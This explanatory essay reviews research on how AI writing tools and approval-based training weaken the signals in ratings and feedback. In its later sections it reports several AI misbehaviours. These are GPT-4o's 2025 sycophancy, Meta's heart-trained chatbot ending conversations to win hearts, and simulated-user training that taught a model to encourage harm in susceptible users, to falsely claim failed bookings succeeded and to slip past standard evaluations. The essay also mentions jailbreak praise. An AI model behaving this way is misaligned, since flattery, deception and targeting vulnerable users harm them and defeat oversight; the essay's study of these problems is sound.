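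Galdin and Silbert measured how well each proposal was tailored to the job by having a language model grade it from 0 to 2 on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task. Five questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal scored zero on these if the worker had copied it almost word for word from another application. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a sample that people also graded, the model's scores were at least as close to a person's as two people's scores were to each other.

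Before ChatGPT, a tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when bids averaged $149. The score also predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, largely because it reflected how long the worker had spent on the application. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on average, so a signal can be informative even if it takes little effort to produce.

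By the spring of 2024, the same advantage was worth only about $15. Proposals written with the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-assisted proposals, those that took longer scored lower. Tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result, but the time a worker spent still did. Employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

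The proposals' scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, but a high score no longer showed that the worker had made an effort. A developer therefore can't tell whether written feedback is still informative just by checking that it remains varied.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal altogether by modeling the pre-ChatGPT market and simulating it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price alone. Their reputation and other visible traits helped little because these explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

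Employers barely suffered in the simulation because average wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the weaker workers. A company that trains a model on uninformative feedback can't count on a similar discount. The simulation removes the signal completely, while in the real market the signal lost less than half of its dollar value, so the actual effect on hiring was probably smaller.

### How employers adapted

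A second study of the same site, Cui, Dias and Ye's *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), examined how employers responded to 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs from January to September 2023. It used a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in important words between the application and the job post. After the site introduced its AI tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting an applicant privately) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool was introduced, so the tool may not account for the whole change.

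People who didn't use the tool also lost credibility. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for their applications and by 70% for applications written with the tool. Employers couldn't reliably tell the two apart, so they discounted both. If some raters start generating their comments with a tool, a developer may likewise have to give less weight to comments from raters who still write their own.

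Employers who had recently hired on the site reacted more strongly than those new to it. The link between callbacks and workers' reputation also became about 22% stronger. This is a sensible response, since past jobs are harder to fake than a letter, but it favours established workers over good newcomers.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the overall rates of hiring and completing jobs. But employers could fill just as many jobs while choosing less able people, as Galdin and Silbert's simulation predicts, and the overall rates would not show it.

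A sample of the work can also replace the lost signal. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. This takes more effort than reading a letter, but to pass the trial, an applicant must be able to do at least that part of the job.

### Who gains most from the tool

AI doesn't always make writing less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argue that the outcome depends on how much AI helps experts compared with everyone else. In their model, the quality of a pitch is

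$$s = a + e_n + e_g + \epsilon$$

Here $a$ is the sender's effort, $e_n$ their expertise, $e_g$ the boost they get from AI, and $\epsilon$ chance. In equilibrium everyone makes the same effort, so pitches differ only because of the other three.

Suppose expertise and chance each have a variance of 1, and the AI boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, a pitch removes half of an evaluator's uncertainty about the sender's expertise. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it acts as extra noise, and the pitch removes only a quarter. But if experts tend to get a much larger boost, with a correlation of 0.7, the pitch removes about two-thirds. In this example, pitches are more informative with AI than without it once the correlation between boost and expertise passes about 0.44.

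Cowgill and colleagues tested the model by asking job candidates and entrepreneurs to write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average, and their demand for other, more expensive evidence, such as background checks, by 6–9%. Non-experts seemed to gain slightly more from ChatGPT than experts did, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.072).

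Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, experts gained significantly more than non-experts, and evaluators judged the experts more accurately when the experts could use ChatGPT. One possible reason is that these experts had more to say than they could express in English on their own.

The effect of AI help can also depend on which parts of a text it improves. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters, so these applicants did not get more interviews.

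Writing tools could make written feedback on a chatbot's answers a better or worse sign that the rater read them. A tool that polishes comments helps a rater who has found a mistake but struggles to explain it in English, while a rater who found nothing still has little to say. If the tool also looks for mistakes, it helps the rater who never read the answer most, and the comment no longer shows that anyone read it.

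## Why people express approval they may not hold

A rater who has read an answer carefully may still rate it more highly than they think it deserves, whether to be polite, to avoid trouble with whoever they are rating, to impress an audience, or to influence what they get next. A developer who wants more honest ratings could try privacy, which hides a rating from onlookers, or anonymity, which also hides the rater's identity from the recipient, or could require raters to give something up to approve an answer. Which of these helps depends on the rater's motive.

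### Politeness to a computer

People usually speak more kindly of someone's work when that person asks. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people are also kinder to a computer that asks about itself. Thirty students worked with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings, and their ratings varied less from person to person. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

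Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people. A computer taught them 20 facts about American culture, tested them, told everyone they had got eight of the twelve questions right, and praised its own teaching. They then rated the computer on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly", some on the same computer and others on a different one. In the original experiment, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. In the repeat, it was 5.7 on both.

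Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. The original experiment had just ten people in each group, so it may also have exaggerated the effect. But the new result doesn't rule out politeness. Heyselaar notes that people today may assume all computers share data, in which case they might have been polite on both computers.

It's unclear what this implies for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will respond socially to chatbots because they are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. In an informal online survey reported in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, nearly half of respondents said they were often polite to the chatbot, and about 16% said they "just give orders". But Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage or appease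 an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer.

None of this measures whether people rate a chatbot more kindly when the chatbot itself asks. A developer could find out by having the chatbot ask half its users for a rating and using a separate survey page to ask the rest. If the survey produced lower ratings, moving the question there would remove some of the politeness. Hiding ratings from other users wouldn't reduce it, because the politeness isn't meant for them. Making ratings slightly burdensome to give would reduce it, but would also remove some mild, genuine approval.

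### Fear of retaliation

Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other in public, and whoever rated second could see the first rating. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides gave poor ratings, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with their own typically did so within a day.

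In 2007 eBay let buyers add detailed ratings, which sellers could see only as averages. When buyers who gave a seller the lowest detailed ratings also left a negative public rating, the seller retaliated with a negative rating 47% of the time. When they left a positive public rating instead, the seller retaliated only 0.4% of the time. About 15% of these very dissatisfied buyers left a positive public rating, plausibly because they feared retaliation.

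To see how much less informative ratings become when buyers fear retaliation, Bolton and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 192 students. Sellers chose the quality of the goods they delivered, and buyers then rated them. In the open version, sellers could see a buyer's rating before giving their own. In the second, both sides rated blind. The third kept the open ratings but added a detailed one that sellers couldn't see. Buyers judged mediocre goods more harshly in the second and third versions. A seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality in the open version, and about 80% in the other two.

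Retaliation was rare on eBay, occurring in less than 1.2% of transactions in which both sides left a rating. But if the threat of retaliation works, raters withhold criticism and there is little to retaliate against. A developer therefore can't conclude that raters feel free to criticise just because nobody has punished them for it.

Hiding individual ratings from the person being rated largely solves the problem of praise given for fear of retaliation. Charging for praise would not, because a buyer who expects retaliation would pay to avoid it. The problem is probably small among chatbot users, since a chatbot can't give them a bad rating in return. Paid raters may be more affected if they think they could lose their next contract for criticising a company's model.

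### Reluctance to do harm

People may also inflate a rating out of kindness to the person they are rating. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers. The share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in all four other marketplaces for which they had data.

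Better work could explain some of this increase. To separate better work from lower standards, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early comments to predict an employer's star rating from their written comment, then applied it to later comments. The predicted ratings rose much less than the actual ones, and the researchers estimate that lower standards caused more than half of the increase.

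The site's private feedback offers a useful natural comparison. From April 2013, the site asked employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers.

| Private answer | Share of employers | Gave a public rating above 4.75 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
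| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

Among employers who privately answered "definitely not", 28% gave the freelancer four stars or more in public. Almost nobody praised a freelancer in private while criticising them in public.

The public ratings were still informative. The figures in the table imply that about 5% of ratings above 4.75 stars came from employers who would not rehire the freelancer, compared with 15% of all ratings. Public ratings of three stars or less came almost entirely from such employers. When raters lean towards approval, their rare criticism is more reliable than their praise, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts.

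Some employers told the site that they feared retaliation, and others that they didn't want to harm the freelancer. A later change to the site helps to separate these motives. After collecting private scores for ten months, the site began to publish them as averages over batches of employers, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores started rising immediately, although the tone of written comments barely changed. Employers were still nearly anonymous, but their scores now affected freelancers' income. Filippas and colleagues conclude that anonymity alone doesn't prevent score inflation.

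Employers' concern for freelancers explains why ratings keep rising instead of settling at a generous level. Once most freelancers have five stars, four stars looks like a warning, so employers give five to someone who would once have received four. This raises the average and makes four stars look even worse.

Privacy counters the wish to protect the person being rated only while the rating has no consequences for them. Imposing a cost on raters works poorly, because an employer may accept it to protect a freelancer. But people have less reason to protect a chatbot. Filippas and colleagues suggest that ratings are less inflated in impersonal settings, such as product reviews on Amazon, and a thumbs-down for a chatbot seems closer to a product review than to a rating of a freelancer.

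### Playing to an audience

In *The Epistemology of Moral Praise and Moral Criticism* (2021), the philosopher Licon uses signalling theory to ask when strangers mean what they say about other people's moral conduct. Licon argues that praise carries little risk because hardly anyone resents a compliment, while criticism can provoke retaliation. A stranger's criticism is therefore more likely to be sincere than a stranger's praise, other things being equal. Licon limits the claim to Western societies, where most of the supporting studies took place.

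The risk of retaliation isn't enough to show that a critic is sincere. An insincere critic faces the same angry target as a sincere one, and may gain more from an approving crowd. Licon considers a worker who criticizes a colleague's insensitive Halloween costume to look virtuous, and replies that most people avoid such risks, that observers particularly dislike hypocrites, and that anger is hard to fake. The last two points are stronger because they describe difficulties that mainly affect insincere critics. The argument is much weaker for chatbots, because a thumbs-down is as safe as a thumbs-up.

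On 12 June 2024, the social network X hid the names of people who like a post from everyone except the post's author. If fear of onlookers had kept people from liking embarrassing or controversial posts, likes for those posts should have increased after the change.

Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, looked for this increase in 153,704 posts from the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. They compared likes for accounts that people might not want to be seen endorsing, such as politicians, extremists and sex workers, with likes for actors, singers, gamers and technology commentators. For the riskier accounts, they also compared likes with reposts, which remained public. They found no detectable increase in either comparison. In a separate survey of 203 X users, some said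 they would be slightly more willing to like risky posts in private, but the group's average didn't change significantly. Chuai and colleagues think people may not act on such intentions.

The result doesn't show that likes were sincere all along. Suppose 100 people had avoided liking a politician's post because their colleagues might see it, and another 100 had liked it only to impress their friends. Hiding the names would add the first 100 likes and remove the second 100. The likes would be more honest, but the total would stay the same, so a study that counts likes couldn't detect the change. People who wanted to please the author also had the same reason to click as before, since the author could still see their names.

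When approval is private, people have no reason to perform it for onlookers, even if the total number of approvals stays the same. Attaching a cost to approval might strengthen that reason, because an expensive show of support can impress an audience more than a free one. Most thumbs-up clicks on chatbots are already invisible to other users, so the desire to impress others matters more when people post their conversations on social media or organise support for a favourite model.

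### Clicking to shape what comes next

People sometimes give or withhold approval to influence what an algorithm shows them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and varied what listeners knew about its recommendation algorithm and how much their behaviour would affect later outcomes. They conclude that people commonly adapt their behaviour to steer recommendations. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want the platform to show them too much of it.

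The survey relies on people's own accounts, and taking part in the experiment may have made them more aware of the habit. Still, it shows that strategic behaviour can hide genuine approval as well as create false approval. A chatbot user could give a thumbs-up to a mediocre short answer because they want shorter answers in future. The user would be honest about their preference, but a developer who read the click as a judgement of that answer would be wrong.

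Hiding the click from other users makes no difference here, because the person wants the system to record it. Anonymity would help if it stopped the click from affecting that person's own recommendations, though some people would still try to influence the model for everyone. Requiring more effort to click would deter only those who expect little benefit. Letting users ask directly for shorter answers might work better, because they would no longer need to use ratings to get them.

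### Praise in chatbot logs

People also praise and criticise chatbots in the conversation itself. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examines such remarks in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from the model-voting site Arena, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their chats.

The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. A message could contain praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for missing information. Two researchers agreed on the labels reasonably well. Negative feedback was common in later messages, and praise was rare.

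For a larger analysis, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, find the feedback. Within each collection, they compared 1,000 user requests that had led to praise with 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 random ones. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When they read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing.

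In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise had the lowest quality on a standard rubric, averaging 0.18 compared with 0.31 for random requests. Many came from people trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its own rules. They praised it for cooperating, to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored 0.33, slightly above the 0.31 for random ones. One likely reason for the difference is that LMSYS attracts people who want to test a model's limits, while WildChat's users more often had ordinary tasks.

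The automatic labels make these comparisons uncertain. On the conversations the researchers labelled themselves, only about a quarter of the messages that GPT-4o-mini marked as praise were praise, and it found only about a third of the real cases. The differences in toxicity were also small. The jailbreaking examples are therefore better evidence that such praise exists than of how common it is.

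Praise after a jailbreak may be strategic, sincere or both, since the user may also be delighted with the forbidden answer. Rewarding the answer teaches the model to break its rules either way, so the distinction hardly matters for training. Anonymity wouldn't discourage strategic praise, because the user gives it to influence the model's later answers in the same conversation. A developer has to judge separately whether the answer was acceptable, as Meta did with its safety reward model.

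The researchers also tested whether feedback from the logs could improve two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They first trained the models towards answers that users praised and away from answers that drew negative feedback. On WildBench, a test of long, difficult requests from real users, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS and to 24.3 after training on WildChat. Mistral's score barely changed with LMSYS but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat.

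The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn negative feedback, and trained the models on those answers. In one version GPT-4o-mini was given the request, the old answer and the user's complaint, and in the other it was given only the request. Including the old answer and complaint improved results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 shorter questions, but worsened them in all four on WildBench. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. GPT-4 graded both tests, so the scores don't directly measure what users would have thought of the new models.

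### People who never rate

Even if every rating were sincere, the people who give ratings might differ from those who don't. Very few messages at Meta receive a heart, so small differences in who responds can have a large effect.

Suppose 10,000 people read a funny answer, A, which 6,000 like and 4,000 dislike. Because it's funny, 3% of the people who like it click thumbs-up, while only 1% of those who dislike it click thumbs-down. The developer sees 180 positive ratings and 40 negative ones, or 82% approval, when the true figure is 60%. Another 10,000 people read answer B, which is duller but better. Of these, 7,000 like it and 3,000 dislike it, and 1% of each group click, so the developer sees 70 positive ratings and 30 negative ones. Answer A appears to win by 82% to 70%, even though B has more support and every rating is sincere.

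Dissatisfied people may also say nothing. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay transactions. In Bolton and colleagues' samples from the United States and Germany, fewer than 2% of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn. They also describe an experiment on eBay in which sellers who split the gains from a trade unfairly received fewer ratings than those who split them fairly.

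Chatbot users are probably more likely to voice dissatisfaction than satisfaction, because a complaint may get them a better answer in the next message, while praise gains them little. A developer who counts remarks in the conversation could therefore conclude that users are unhappier than they are. Clicking a thumbs-down button doesn't bring the same immediate benefit, so thumb ratings and remarks may differ for the same answer.

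Privacy can encourage feedback from people who stay silent out of fear, but it may discourage others who rate partly to get a rating in return. In the laboratory market, blind ratings reduced the share of buyers who left feedback from about 80% to 68%, and the share of sellers from about 60% to 34%. Adding a cost to rating would usually make the sample less representative, because it favours people with strong opinions. Asking a random sample of users and getting most of them to answer would help more. But a high response rate doesn't make the answers honest. About 82% of employers in the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied left ratings, and the ratings still became inflated.

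## What models learn when they are trained on approval

Politeness, fear and strategy distort ratings whatever the model does. Training on ratings adds the problem of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. One common form is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice.

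### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

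OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and how much users like the answers. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used its memory of the user, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy by weakening the main reward, which had limited it.

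Suppose the main reward is 0.3 higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward and the change to memory each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.1, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, so training pushes the model towards it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside OpenAI, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account describes training the same update without the thumbs reward, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

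OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the release, but its automated tests of the model's behaviour and its A/B tests generally looked good. In the A/B tests, a small share of users tried the new version while the rest kept the old one. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the A/B tests measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering users will also get them in a test, so the good result couldn't show that the answers had improved.

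Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees described a clearer warning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched the model because its metrics were good, despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

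On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. But the restored version came from one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some volunteers try new models early. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. This last promise is the most important because it lets OpenAI reject a model based on other evidence even when users approve of it.

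In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery when users tire of it, but some don't. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

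### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta's work on heart reactions gives cleaner evidence than the GPT-4o update, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], the reward model that predicts hearts. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

| | P[Love] weight 0 | P[Love] weight 0.1 | P[Love] weight 0.3 |
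|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from real users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 19%.

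The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula can roughly convert the fall in score into a preference rate. A gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer over the most heart-trained version's about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it affects ordinary answers that nobody would have rated.

The most visible change was that the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation.

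The chatbot started signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" because users often leave a heart to end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, so the chatbot learned to end conversations itself. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. The hearts may all have been sincere, but training rewarded the farewell as if it had caused the heart, when both came from the conversation ending.

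Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding the chatbot for hearts only when its answer is already helpful enough, instead of adding the heart and helpfulness scores together. The chatbot could then say goodbye to a user who was leaving, but would gain nothing by saying it to one who still needed help.

### Why predicting clicks isn't enough

Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked how well P[Love] predicted them. They used P[Love] to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained on hearts, on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts when real users tried these versions. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta can use P[Love] to help decide which versions to release, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

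The correlation shows that P[Love] learned to predict which answers get hearts, but not that better answers get them. If hearts depended only on warmth, a reward model could predict them perfectly and still give a warm, wrong answer the same score as a warm, correct one. P[Love] partly shares this weakness. Users do leave hearts on factual answers they believe are correct, but Han and colleagues found the model poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones and thought it useful mainly for tone and style.

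Average P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions of the chatbot trained to win hearts. Real hearts rose too, so the scores correctly predicted the direction of the change. Han and colleagues had generally found a positive correlation between hearts and helpfulness, but helpfulness fell in both versions.

To learn whether heart reactions measure a response's value, a developer needs to compare them with something that doesn't depend on approval, such as whether the code worked or the medical advice was right. Return visits also correlate with heart reactions, but they aren't enough to show value because people may come back for the warmth of the responses.

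### Training on simulated users

An average can also hide what a model does to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to play the users and rate a chatbot's answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all their tests. They trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

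| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Say the booking succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

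These habits appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved much worse after training.

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave properly with everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

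A chatbot earns the most reward by treating susceptible users differently. If 2 of 100 users are susceptible, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 of them, and one that encourages everyone pleases 2. A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the rest sound advice pleases all 100. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would find nothing wrong in about 98% of them.

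Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up to three-quarters of the data. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had stopped training from rewarding false claims, but training still didn't reward admitting the error. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to encourage harm from borderline cases that got through.

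Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original, probably because the tests lacked the cues that set off its harmful behaviour. Safety training improved some scores without making the chatbot safer in the therapy setting.

The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions and call the advice setting unrealistic, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful answers. It does show that a model can learn in training to identify such people if they exist, and even a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users is many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of its users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during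 conversations with ChatGPT. These cases show that some users were vulnerable, but not that the chatbot had learned to treat them differently.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Later work has examined how training magnifies a bias towards agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard training objective. In the notation used earlier, its ideal result is

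$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The factor grows faster when the penalty $\beta$ for differing from the starting model is smaller.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model would agree with it 20% of the time, and 60 of 100 raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. The reward for agreeing is then higher than the reward for correcting by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. If rewards don't vary within either type of answer, training has the following effect.

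| Penalty $\beta$ | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

A 60–40 preference among raters can produce a model that nearly always agrees. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, it would agree about 7% of the time after training with a penalty of 0.2. A model that already assigns high probability to the correct answer produces few agreeing answers for training to strengthen.

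The same mechanism can also make answers more truthful. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased the rate of agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

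They also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will prefer the answer that repeats it. If so, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are especially risky, since users are usually rating answers to their own prompts. Nobody has tested this directly.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that raters generally want flattery. In the study, a language model graded how far each answer in three datasets of human comparisons agreed with the user, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The datasets were Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with comparisons by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, with comparisons by visitors to the model-voting site; and Community Alignment, with comparisons by annotators in five countries.

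People preferred the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreeing with claims that deserved it, such as correct statements of fact. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

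The preference for agreement therefore depends on who rates and what they rate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, and Shapira and colleagues' result shows why a weak preference in the data isn't reassuring by itself. The preference in the Chatbot Arena data is large, and it occurs in the kind of case where a good adviser would disagree.

Removing users' ratings wouldn't remove sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge instead of human raters. Some of the judge's rubrics stressed 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, while others stressed the opposite. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests with the first kind of rubric and 36.9% with the second. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate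 agreement by an average of 7 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, but the result makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible.

Training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a mistaken belief. A developer who trains on hearts to make a chatbot friendlier should check whether its accuracy has fallen.

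Users may not notice the problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophancy also made people trust the models more. This approval is induced, and asking the same people for more ratings would only add more of it.

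### When comparing two chatbots makes truth pay

Sycophantic errors can arise even when raters only want the right answer. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who compares two chatbots. One has the information needed to answer, the other is guessing, and the judge tries to pick the informed one. Training rewards each chatbot only for being picked.

Suppose the question is how much a company's sales changed last year, and every value from −10% to +10% is equally likely. The judge's rough estimate is off by up to five points, so any answer more than five points from it must be wrong. The informed chatbot's true answer always passes this check. If only one answer passes, the judge knows which chatbot to pick.

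If both pass, the judge has no reason to think either more likely to be true, and might toss a coin. But then a guesser does best by guessing near the middle of the range, because the judge's rough idea is more often there than near the ends. A guess of 0% passes half the time, and a guess of +10% only a quarter of the time. With a coin toss, the first wins 25% of the time and the second 12.5%. Training would push the guesser towards answers that judges already find plausible. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as a form of sycophancy.

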